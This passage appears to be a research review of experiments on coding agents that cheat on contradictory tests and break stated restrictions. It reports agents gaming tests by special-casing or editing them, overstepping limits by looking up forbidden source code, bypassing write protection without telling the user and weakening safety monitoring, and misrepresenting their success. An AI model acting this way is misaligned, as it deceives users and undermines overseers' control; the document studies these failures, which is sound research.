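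These figures come from the strictest of several prompts, which told the model to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description, and not to tailor its code to the tests. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated up to 92 percent of the time with looser prompts and 1 percent with the strictest. The older o3 still cheated 33 percent of the time with the strictest prompt. On the real projects, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 percent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50 percent.

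Giving models a way to end the task helped much more on real projects. When they could flag the task for a human and finish immediately, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The strict prompt had already told models to stop, but without this option the harness kept returning failed tests and asking for another attempt.

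Restricting access to the tests also reduced cheating. Hiding the tests cut it almost to zero but lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them without lowering those scores, but models could still write special cases for them.

### Do newer models still cheat?

Some models mostly keep to the restrictions they are told about. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) ran 348 of the real-project tasks with contradictory tests and kept the benchmark's instructions against cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 cheated on 28 to 30 percent of the tasks, and Claude Fable 5 cheated on 18 percent. Those rates are well below Opus 4.1's 50 percent, though the newer models could exchange more messages before time ran out.

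The researchers then gave each model notes it had written during ten earlier sessions, in which a test was out of date and updating it was the right fix. With the notes, Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29 to 74 percent, while Fable 5's rose only from 18 to 19 percent. The instructions had not changed, so a procedure that was correct in one project can evidently outweigh an explicit rule in another. This could matter because agents increasingly keep such notes between sessions.

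Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, used much simpler tasks. Each of 20 small Python exercises had five tests, one of which contradicted the description. The prompt told the agent to follow the description and not to change the test file, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and reported the contradiction in 238 of their 240 runs. The other five models cheated often:

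| Model | Runs with cheating, out of 120 | Runs in which it edited the test file | Cheating runs in which it clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 70 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 23 |

Agents broke the one unambiguous ban, on editing the test file, in only 27 of 840 runs across all seven models. When they cheated, they nearly always changed the program to satisfy the faulty test, and the prompt didn't specify whether the description or the tests took priority.

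The researchers then added a short instruction saying that the description took priority, that the agent should leave a contradictory test failing and explain why, and that this outcome was acceptable. No model cheated in any of the 280 runs with this instruction. The five models in the table had cheated in 88 percent of the matching runs without it.

Telling agents that a human would review every change was less effective, and less consistent, than giving them a clear instruction about what to do. It lowered cheating from 97 to 75 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 95 to 43 percent for Kimi K3, but made little or no difference to the other three models.

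### Going beyond what the user allowed

Agents also break stated restrictions on tasks without contradictory tests. In *ProgramBench* (2026), models had to rebuild existing programs from scratch. One version gave them internet access, but the prompt still prohibited cheating. A panel of nine model judges flagged cheating in 36 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tasks, 21 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's and 20 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's, mostly because the agents had looked up the original source code. GPT-5 mini's rate was 1 percent.

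Newer results are mixed. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) counted how often agents broke the rules in tasks they appeared to pass. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of software repair, Claude Opus 4.7 broke the rules in 12 of 49 such tasks and GPT-6 Astra in none of 96. Across four other benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra broke them in one of 317 tasks. On one of those four, GPT-5.6 Sol broke them in three of 24.

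OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

In another experiment by Lim and Neo, the user asked agents questions, such as why a piece of code was slow, but did not request any changes. Kimi K3 still changed files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. Some of those edits affected only comments or documentation.

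Such experiments give models unusual opportunities to break a rule, so they don't show how often models break rules in everyday work. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of them.

### Three explanations for a violation

If an agent breaks a rule because it doesn't know the rule exists, stating the rule should prevent most violations. If it mistakes a deliberate block for a technical fault, as could happen with the 403 errors in Davidovich and colleagues' Boundary-Bench, telling it that the block is deliberate should be enough. If it knows the rule but puts the task first, repeating the rule should change little, but a clear order of priorities or an acceptable way to stop might help.

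Lim and Neo's experiment with a write-protected file tests these predictions most directly, because it used the same 100 starting points with and without a rule against bypassing the protection. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing it when given the rule, so a willingness to knowingly break a stated rule for the sake of the task can't explain most of their earlier bypasses.

The experiment can't fully separate not knowing the rule from mistaking the protection for a fault, because the new instruction corrected both at once. Recognizing that a protection is deliberate may not always stop a model from removing it. In one session without the rule, Terra correctly identified the protection as deliberate but removed it anyway and never told the user. It may have assumed that the user's request gave it permission.

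Kimi K3's 13 remaining violations fit the third explanation better, since the rule was in its instructions. In one session it acknowledged the rule and then looked for a way around it. In another it tried to change the file's permissions, reread the rule, and put the new code in a different file, which looks more like a habit corrected too late than a decision to put the task first.

These sessions were partly simulated. Each began with a real coding session, but another model then played the user and wrote the computer's responses. A model also judged whether a violation had occurred, although it agreed with a human reviewer on all eight sampled cases the reviewer could decide.

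In Ozer and Nti's exercises, agents rarely cheated out of ignorance. Two model judges found that the agent had recognized the contradiction between the description and the tests in 97 percent of the runs with cheating. This seems to support the third explanation, but a short instruction stopped the cheating completely. Most of the models chose the tests when nobody had said which mattered more, so an agent can know every rule and still break one because it doesn't know which takes priority.

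The results from real projects are harder to explain this way. The strict prompt in ImpossibleBench told models what to do about a contradictory test, yet several recent Claude models cheated on more than a quarter of the tasks. Some may have put passing the tests first, and others may have missed the contradiction, which is much harder to spot in a large project than in a ten-line exercise. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified following a faulty test as a way to keep older code working. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

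### Does it matter how the rule is explained?

The most detailed experiment on wording concerns office purchasing, not code. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models recommend a supplier under an environmental regulation that favored certified companies, which charged nearly twice as much. When the prompt described the regulation as one that "requires" certified suppliers and included no penalty, ten of the models complied every time.

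The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, the same as the saving from the cheapest supplier. Compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 percent for Gemma 4, while five models still complied every time. The extra information apparently led some models to treat the fine as the price of breaking the rule. Across the study, the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning in 96 percent of violations, so most violations did not come from overlooking it.

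More explanation can therefore reduce compliance, depending on what it contains. *From Denial to Detour* (2026) also found that adding a recovery hint to an error message could lead a model to attempt what the restriction was meant to prevent.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) recommends giving agents a reason for each rule, because research suggests that people comply more consistently with rules they understand. This is plausible for agents too, but no published coding experiment seems to have varied only the explanation. The closest are Lim and Neo's comparison, which added a rule without a reason, and a small test by Woo and colleagues, which added a note to a refusal.

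A better experiment could use one blocked download and vary only the error message:

| Message | What it would test |
|---|---|
| "403 Forbidden" | How agents respond to a bare error |
| "This block is deliberate, not a fault." | Whether they had mistaken it for a technical problem |
| "Project policy prohibits downloads from this site." | Whether they needed to know the specific rule |
| The same rule, with the reason for it | Whether understanding the purpose improves compliance |
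| The same rule, with a permitted source | Whether they break it because they see no other way to finish |

A sixth version could give both the reason and the permitted source. If the agent still broke the restriction in every version, and its log showed that it had read the message, that would suggest it was putting the task ahead of the restriction.

Researchers would have to count violations and completed tasks separately, because naming a permitted source makes the task easier even for an agent that would never have broken the rule. They should also include tasks with no permitted solution. Boundary-Bench has both solvable and impossible tasks, so it would be a convenient starting point.
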